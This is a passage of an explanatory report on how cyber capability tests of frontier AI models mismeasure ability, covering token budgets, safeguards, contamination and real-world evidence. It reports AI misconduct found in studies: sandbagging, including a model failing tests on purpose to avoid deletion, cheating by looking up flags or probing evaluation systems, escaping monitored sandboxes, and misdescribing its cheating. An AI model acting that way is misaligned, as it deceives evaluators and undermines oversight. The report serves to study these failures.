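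A low token limit can make models look much less capable than they are. AISI estimates the time horizon of the best models, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that they complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI uses for its long-term trend, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is less certain, because the longest task in the suite was only 12 hours when AISI described it a couple of months earlier. But the estimate for one recent model also rose, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

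Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A test with a fixed token limit therefore tends to understate the capability of the newest models most, and those are the models a pre-release test is meant to assess.

It is harder to say how much ability tests still miss at the largest budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper from June 2026, found that all ten models it examined on hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

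"Still improving" can mean very little, however. The paper calculated the rate of improvement at the limit as:

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This gives the gain in percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. In the paper, a model counted as still improving if that gain was at least 1 point, so a model that gained only a third of a point when its token budget doubled would qualify.

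Extra tokens don't help on every test. On a set of programming tasks that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. Hacking often allows this, since a model can try an exploit and see whether it works, so cyber tests are probably among those that a tight budget distorts most.

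### The scaffold

The scaffold affects how well a model can use its tokens. AISI and Irregular both used scaffolds that helped models keep track of earlier work, but they could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. AISI says its simple scaffold lowers success rates.

The extra prompts in ExploitBench helped GPT-5.5 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a more elaborate scaffold is not always better. Testers who use one scaffold for every model can compare the models fairly, but they may get the best out of only some of them. If they adapt the scaffold to each model instead, they get closer to its real limit, but it is harder to tell whether one model is better or merely had more help. They may not have time to do both during a short period of access.

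### Why testers switch off the safeguards

AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that this is normal practice for cyber evaluations.

A tester without this access would measure the model and its safeguards together. If a model could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, but a filter blocked nine attempts in ten, someone testing it through an ordinary account would record a score of 8%. That score would be a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but far too low for a criminal who found a way round the filter, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. It would also be too low for a spy who stole the model and ran it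 without the filter.

Even with the filters off, a model may refuse a task because of its training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

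AISI left refusals out of that calculation. Counting them as failures would have given a success rate of about 16%, assuming the model refused equally often in every sandbox. The lower figure is a better guide to what the model would do for an ordinary user, while the higher one better indicates what it could do for someone who had trained it not to refuse.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model trained to stop refusing openly may instead do the task badly. A developer who trains out refusals to help testers could therefore accidentally give them a version that underperforms.

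Testing without safeguards is also riskier. In nine of 43 runs in AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes the tests safer but may make them understate ability slightly more than before.

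### The version that testers receive

Developers often keep improving a model while a government is testing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had not given AISI the newer, stronger version, the first results would have remained the official estimate despite being out of date.

A model can also become more useful to attackers without changing, as people build better scaffolds for it and tokens get cheaper. An attempt that only a well-funded laboratory would pay for in January may be within a small criminal group's budget by December. A test limited to the number of tokens attackers could afford at release would miss this.

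Anyone can also continue training an open-weight model. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct solution sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been hiding any ability. A few people with some computing power might therefore get better results from a published model than the government did.

Governments can reduce these errors by testing later, but a later test gives less warning. American officials prefer to test nearly finished models, so the version they test should be close to the one that customers first receive, but they still can't test the scaffolds that people will build over the following year.

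### Deliberate underperformance

The causes described so far are limits on what testers can provide. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse than it could.

By 2024 researchers had demonstrated several of the abilities a model would need to understate what it can do on a test. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, showed that models could adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly unless they received a password. Because the researchers held the password, they could measure exactly how much ability each model was hiding. Meinke and colleagues found that models would scheme in scenarios designed to tempt them.

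These experiments showed that models could sandbag, but not that they did so in ordinary tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a case that comes closer to showing this. A model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. AISI had found no spontaneous sandbagging by the end of 2025, but that is reassuring only if AISI would have noticed it.

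AISI studied this question in a game it published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three had no such training, but the red team gave some of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team then had to find the two underperforming models. In the first phase it could read records of the models' work, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase it could also train them.

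| Model | What it was doing | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tests | Wrongly cleared | Correctly suspected |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking puzzles only | Correctly suspected | Wrongly cleared |
| Maple | Hiding nothing | Wrongly suspected | Correctly cleared |
| Baobab | Hiding nothing | Wrongly suspected | Wrongly suspected |
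| Yew | Hiding nothing | Wrongly suspected | Wrongly suspected |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. After 160 hours of work in the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release.

Oak is the most relevant model here because it hid only its hacking ability. The blue team suspected Oak after a different prompt raised its score by 8 percentage points. The team had 80 more hours in the second phase, but it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles and dropped its suspicion. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed Oak.

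AISI evaluated ten detection methods, some only after the game. Reading the records and changing the prompts worked poorly. These methods had done better in a practice game with simpler models, but even there they missed one of the two underperforming models. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, picked up a real signal but also raised false alarms. The best method was to train a model on one correct solution to the kind of task being tested, which brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. Training on other kinds of task or training models not to refuse did not achieve this.

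Even the best method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This may not matter much for a cyber evaluation, because officials mainly want to know whether a model can break into a network. A success after training shows that it can, whatever caused the earlier failures.

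But testers can use this method only if they can train the model, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. They also need a correct solution to train it on. People who write capture-the-flag puzzles have one, but when AISI finished building Zero Energy, nobody knew how to solve it.

The game was in some ways harder than real testing. The red team trained its models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, so the models did not have to reason about whether to do it. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also resist training in a way that Cedar and Oak did not. With one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, AISI could not estimate how often testers would catch real sandbagging.

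Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch the models of 2025 if they tried to sandbag. That has become less safe to assume, because testers have less to read when a model can do more without writing its reasoning down. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

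### Do models know when they are being tested?

To sandbag only during tests, a model would have to recognise them. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure comes from tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not from tests of hacking ability.

Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested suggests that it could meet one of the conditions for sandbagging. It doesn't show that the model had a goal of scoring low or acted on one. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might raise the same suspicion about real work. The suspicion is useful evidence of that ability only if it is rare during real work.

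A model can easily recognise a hacking test, because a request to break into a computer and recover a flag is a strong sign of one. Recognising the test could raise or lower the model's score. A model that believes the target is a simulation may be more willing to attack it. But *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a report which found that GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task when testers labelled it as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. The model rarely mentioned the label in its final answer.

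Developers have begun to measure whether test awareness affects what models do. For its safety document on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this effect in readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the records from the model's automated behaviour audit, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, officials can't tell whether to adjust a score up, down or not at all.

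A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how often this happens. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity. Apollo would benefit from such access, but Anthropic could not have produced its 43% figure without it.

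Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite AISI's initial attempts to prevent this.

### Would a developer want a low score?

Developers have a reason to prefer low scores, because a high one can bring delay and official pressure. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, every American developer has known how much official alarm can hurt its business. The auditing game suggests that if a company trained a model to underperform on purpose, testers could miss it.

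Developers' own rules can create a similar incentive. Several companies once promised to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels, so a high score could have stopped their work. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, treats this as a retreat from safety. But it also gives these companies less reason to avoid a high score, because their own rules are now less likely to make them stop work.

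These changes show companies loosening the consequences of a high score, but they are not evidence that any company has lowered a score. Some public evidence suggests the opposite, since OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its own highest cyber risk rating and let AISI test the model with its safeguards off. But a company might be open about one model, perhaps because the model's skill is too obvious to hide or because customers want that skill, and be less open about another.

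Sabotage would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary shortcomings. A developer might supply an early version because the final one was not ready, or allow only a week of testing because its staff were busy. Either could lower the score without any intent to mislead. To judge a low score, outsiders would need to know which version the testers had, how long they had it, and whether they could train it. The American government has published none of this for the classified tests.

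## How far can leaked answers and cheating inflate a score?

A model can also score too high by recovering a flag without doing the hacking the test is meant to measure. Its training data may have contained the answer (contamination), it may look the answer up during the test, or it may take a shortcut that the rules forbid or the task's author never intended.

Leaked answers and each form of cheating need different precautions. New exam questions would stop a student who had seen the paper in advance, but not one who searches for answers on a phone or one who breaks into the marking software to change the marks.

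AISI and CAISI both count looking up a solution as a form of cheating. CAISI calls it "solution contamination", which is easy to confuse with contamination of the training data.

### Why public puzzles leak

After a hacking contest, players and organisers often publish write-ups, which explain how to solve the puzzles and sometimes include the flags. CAISI says many of the Cybench puzzles have write-ups online. A company that collects training text from the web may well collect some of these write-ups, and a model with internet access can search for the rest.

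Governments have used these puzzles too. US AISI tested o1 on them, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia used Cybench and another public set, InterCode. Leaked answers mattered less in that exercise than they would in an estimate of how dangerous a model is, because the exercise was partly about how test settings affect results.

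Tests based on real software flaws have a similar problem, because testers often write the task from public records of the flaw. Even if the task is new and secret, the model may already have read about the flaw behind it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists cybersecurity among the fields where contamination is endemic.

### How much does it help to have seen the answers?

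Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models in five live hacking contests, before anyone had published solutions. The models solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of a public set from 2017 to 2023.

Contamination may explain part of this gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. A website's ratings of the contests suggest the two sets were about equally difficult, though Lee and colleagues call these ratings a coarse measure. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old puzzles still gave a reasonable idea of which model was best.

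Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use anything they remembered about the old puzzles. With that instruction, the models solved 35 of 360 instead of 49. The instruction may also have discouraged them from using general knowledge, and some of the 14-puzzle difference could be luck.

Another approach uses the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If a model is much better at flaws that became public before the cutoff, it may be remembering them. *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software, made this comparison for four models:

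| Model | Success on flaws from before the cutoff | Success on flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But the models had so few successes on newer flaws that the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's 8 successes in 142 tasks are consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 11%.

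*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found similarly small differences on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Success fell from 48.3% before the cutoff to 45.2% after it in one setup, and from 58.6% to 52.4% in another. The second setup scored four points lower overall on a repeat run, so these drops may be due to chance.

It is hard to compare a new model's success rates on flaws published before and after its training cutoff, because few flaws have become public since then. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three such flaws, so it did not calculate a before-and-after success rate.

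Researchers can also disguise flaws that a model may have seen before. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests how well models write programs that detect flaws in code, changed the names in 100 tasks but kept their meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the exact flaw in 10% of the tasks before the change and 1% after it, but its score fell by only three points. The score of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell by two.

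Contamination seems to matter more for contest puzzles than for tests based on real flaws. A model can solve a puzzle by repeating a short memorised string, but a model that remembers a flaw still has to do most of the work of exploiting it. In the kernel exploit study, models succeeded in 7.5% of attempts without a working demonstration of the flaw and in only 22.8% with one.

### Looking up answers during the test

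When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In 63 of the 71 cheating attempts in the logs, the agent copied a flag from an outside source. Human contestants also search the web during a contest, but they look for techniques because nobody has published the answers yet.

In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test records for cheating. NIST reports that in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, models had solved the puzzle by looking up the answer. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit a specific known vulnerability, at least 4.8% of the records contained a false success, meaning the model had caused the required effect without using that vulnerability.

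The rates are low partly because of the models' age. Only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench puzzles by looking up answers, and GPT-5 did so more often. Attempts were also much more common than successes. Every model in one part of the review tried to guess a flag, and none guessed correctly.

Researchers at the security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on the same benchmark. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 Cybench puzzles and internet access. They ran the test with no rule against cheating, with an ordinary rule, and with a strict warning that cheating would mean automatic failure:

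| Instruction | Puzzles passed | Puzzles passed without cheating | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary rule | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Strict warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated the average score by 15 percentage points when no rule forbade it. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a model could not have honestly solved any puzzle it cheated on. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles and cheated on 11 of them. With the ordinary rule, it passed 20 and cheated on none, so its first score was a good estimate of its ability despite the cheating.

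A fairer estimate is that cheating inflated the average score by about six points, from the 36.0% of puzzles that models passed honestly under the ordinary rule to the 41.5% they passed with no rule. The results for individual models are less certain, because each model tried each puzzle only once under each instruction, and two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles by chance.

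### Flags that need no attack

Some high scores result from flaws in the test. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,056 flags that six models had recovered from four public sets of puzzles. The records showed a real attack for 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the answer by reasoning, which human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% fit neither explanation.

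In 151 of those unexplained cases, the puzzle had exposed the flag, so the model could read it without an attack. Only 17 involved memory or look-up. In one of these, DeepSeek's V4-Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, so it called the puzzle "well-known" and gave the flag from memory. On Cybench, 31% of recovered flags had no adequate support, the highest share of the four sets.

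Look-up was also rare in *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. Reviewers found it in 4 of 124 successful runs, though they had no transcript for 10 of the others.

Automatic marking can also credit a model for finding the wrong flaw. CyberGym gives credit for an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) counted only crashes caused by the intended flaw, which lowered the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 from 85.3% to 78.8%. An AI model helped judge which flaw caused each crash, and those judgements still need independent checks. A model that finds a different flaw has still shown some skill, so this error distorts the benchmark score more than it exaggerates the danger.

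### AISI's cheating study

In July 2026 AISI published the most relevant study for government testing, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended route. An action can count as cheating even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

AISI used an AI monitor to read the record of each run, including the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

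| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could explain the gaps between neighbouring models. All the rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

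Common cheating attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and one model tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. It did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

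These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much scores rose. An attempt inflates a published score only if it works, reviewers miss it, and the model could not have solved the task without cheating. Suppose a model attempts to cheat in 14% of runs, one attempt in five works, and reviewers catch nine out of ten successful attempts. Cheating would then add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the score.

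AISI says its staff manually review records for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the results it reports. This is reassuring about known types of cheating, but reviewers could have missed cheating they didn't recognize.

Asking models whether they cheated is too unreliable to replace checking. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge cheating attempts that AISI had found, and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The answers often described the action as allowed, and AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

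The models' written reasoning was not much better at revealing cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself controls when it writes any. In other cases, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

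It is unclear whether better models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no consistent relationship. But NIST cites research from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Even if the rate of cheating stays the same, AISI expects better models to find methods that are harder to detect.

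Cheating can also be evidence of danger. Copying a flag from a website takes little hacking skill, but a model that breaks into the computer running the test may show more skill than the puzzle required, and a willingness to exceed its instructions. Officials would miss this if testers marked the attempt as a failure and threw away the record.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

The independent evaluator METR had a much bigger problem with cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, in this case for a 50% success rate. In its June report, METR (2026) gives three estimates from the same set of attempts:

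| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 robust.

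The estimates differ so much partly because a time horizon, the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, depends heavily on a few long tasks. If testers count cheating on the longest tasks as success, they have little evidence of where the model fails, and their estimate is far longer than any task they tested. Transformer reports that the longest tasks would take a person about a day, whereas the 270-hour estimate is nearly seven working weeks. If testers leave out the cheating attempts, they have no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

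If a government had set a threshold of, say, 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have fallen below it under METR's usual scoring and above it under the other two methods. None of the three methods is obviously right. The usual one underestimates the model if it could have finished some of the tasks without cheating, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the Cybench puzzles once it had a rule to follow.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capability and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible, but METR was relying partly on the developer's own results when the independent test had failed.

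METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, but in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than Sol. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate in one set of tests is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

### Unpublished tasks

Unpublished tasks are the most direct protection against contamination. AISI commissions private tasks, CAISI adds private tasks to CVE-Bench, and the American scheme goes further by classifying its tests. Answers are hardest to leak when nobody has them yet, as with AISI's Zero Energy range.

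The main drawbacks of private tasks are expense and lack of openness. Good ones can take months to build, as Zero Energy did, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes such as exposed flags. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even tests with restricted access can indirectly enter training data, which shortens their useful life. Testing a closed model on its developer's servers also means sending the tasks there and relying on the developer not to train on them.

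Secrecy also does little about the other two problems. Angulo and colleagues sort leaks into five types by the precaution each one defeats, and argue that a private test set prevents only one of them. A model might still know about the flaw behind a private task, or find the answer during the test.

Live contests, which Lee and colleagues recommend, offer new puzzles without the expense of writing them. But contests are short, so testers can't repeat attempts often enough to get precise results. They also can't give next year's model the same puzzles while they are still new, which makes progress harder to measure.

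### Data that only the tester holds

In July 2026 NIST launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that tests models on data the developers have never seen. NIST holds the data in a closed environment, which it says keeps the data out of every model's training. It scores every model the same way and publishes the results.

The programme does not yet test hacking. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, a different part of NIST from CAISI, runs it. The programme shows that a government body can publish scores while keeping its test data hidden, but a score for recognising objects in a video is much safer to publish than one for breaking into a network.

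NIST has to build and protect the infrastructure, and it will accept only a few additional tests and models at first. It warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. A version that tests hacking would need further protections, because an agent that can run programs has more ways to find an answer or interfere with the scoring than a model that only labels images.

### Restricted internet access

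Cutting off internet access prevents most attempts to look up answers. NIST cites a finding by the company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance on some tests by about 15%.

Real attackers have the internet, and models often use it legitimately. In CAISI's tests, they mostly used it to install software and sometimes to read documentation. As a compromise, CAISI runs programming tests offline but lets models in cyber tests install software and visit an approved list of websites, according to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Too short a list makes models look weaker than they are, but adding sites raises the risk that one contains the answers.

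An offline test can still leak answers. CAISI once discovered that somebody had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a file inside the test environment, where models had found it. The barrier that keeps a test offline can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Clear rules

A rule against cheating takes almost no effort to add. In Kouremetis and colleagues' study, the strict warning cut the number of cheated passes from 78 to 11. But eight models still cheated successfully at least once, and the remaining attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test's systems. The models also solved fewer puzzles overall under the strict warning than under the ordinary rule, although chance may explain some of the difference.

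Rules against cheating can be too strict. CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, then realised that this ruled out studying the target program's source code, as human researchers often do. It now allows that but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw. This rule makes sense for testing whether a model can build an exploit by itself, but less sense for testing what a criminal could do with the model, since criminals have no such restriction.

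### Transcript review

Reviewers can catch cheating that the other precautions miss by reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this review as a growing supplement to counting successes. Angulo and colleagues point out that reviewers have to check every run for look-up, because it depends on what the model did with the access it had, so a benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance.

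The main difficulty in checking transcripts for cheating is the time it takes. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it gave them to several AI reviewers and combined their verdicts. People then checked the apparent successes. The AI reviewers were more accurate when they had the intended solution, which a test like Zero Energy lacks.

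AI reviewers make mistakes, especially on long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious actions and a human check. A simple search isn't enough alone. Milner and colleagues tried one that flagged 28% of the genuine solutions and 29% of the unsupported ones, which made it almost useless for telling them apart.

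AISI says that checking for cheating also delays reliable results. The delay is a serious problem when testers have a model for only a few weeks, because they must choose between an early score that may be wrong and a more reliable one later.

Publishing transcripts would let outsiders help look for cheating. When users of SWE-bench, a public programming test, discovered a loophole, they could check published transcripts to see how much it had affected earlier scores. But transcripts of hacking tests could reveal dangerous techniques and the answers to the tasks, so CAISI suggests that testers who can't publish them should at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

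## Do test results match what models do to real systems?

Even a score achieved without cheating comes from an artificial setting. By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence from outside the tests to compare it with. Security teams had used the new models to search their own products for flaws, and a randomised trial had measured how much AI helps people carry out attacks. Agents under test had also accidentally broken into real companies, and criminals and spies had used AI for deliberate break-ins at companies.

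### Flaws in real software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* also cites a Tom's Hardware analysis, which found that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious flaws from fewer than 200 reports that people had checked.

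Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months). These intervals are wide, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller or larger than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics missed the gap because some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

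The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about either model's ability. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 came with safeguards. Epoch AI's review came only about six weeks after GPT-5.5's launch, and criminals need time to turn a new tool into a working operation. The sceptics' argument does show that a high score doesn't by itself lead to disaster.

By contrast, Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told Congress that the threat was real but that the new abilities followed the existing trend and "should not have come as a surprise" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%.

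SWE-bench measures programming, so models may have stayed near the trend there but moved ahead of it at building exploits. The two views also differ less than they seem to, because a model seven months ahead of trend in April has the ability a forecaster would have expected in November. Someone who followed the trend would have foreseen the ability but had seven months less than expected to prepare.

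It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

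Mythos Preview had a less impressive result on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Several AI tools had reportedly checked curl's code already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws, although curl may also have had few left to find.

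Exploit-building scores seem to reflect a real improvement. Epoch AI notes that when Anthropic tried its models on real software, Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control of what the program did, which earlier models rarely managed. In June 2026, public benchmarks for finding flaws offered little to compare with the number found in real software, because all of them were too easy for the best models.

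### Does AI help people attack?

Most government tests measure what a model can do alone, but many attackers will work alongside one. AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much that helps them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three complete attacks, each a series of linked tasks. Only half of the participants could use AI models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

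Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The gains on the easiest attack were larger for novices than for people with a technical background:

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share who completed the easiest attack | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

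Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The trial was too small to measure moderate effects well, so AI may still have made a difference. Suppose half of the participants were novices, and 30% of the novices without AI completed the easiest attack. With about 39 novices in each group, a measured gain of 18 percentage points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39.

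AI helped novices most with the first tasks in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, but helped less with the later steps. If they are right, AI may do more to increase the number of people who attempt attacks than to improve each person's skill.

The results fit the test scores of the time, since no model could complete AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", until April 2026. But the trial ended before then, so it can't show whether the higher scores since have made models more useful to criminals. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had requests refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. A criminal using an open-weight model, or one who had bypassed the safeguards, might have had more help.

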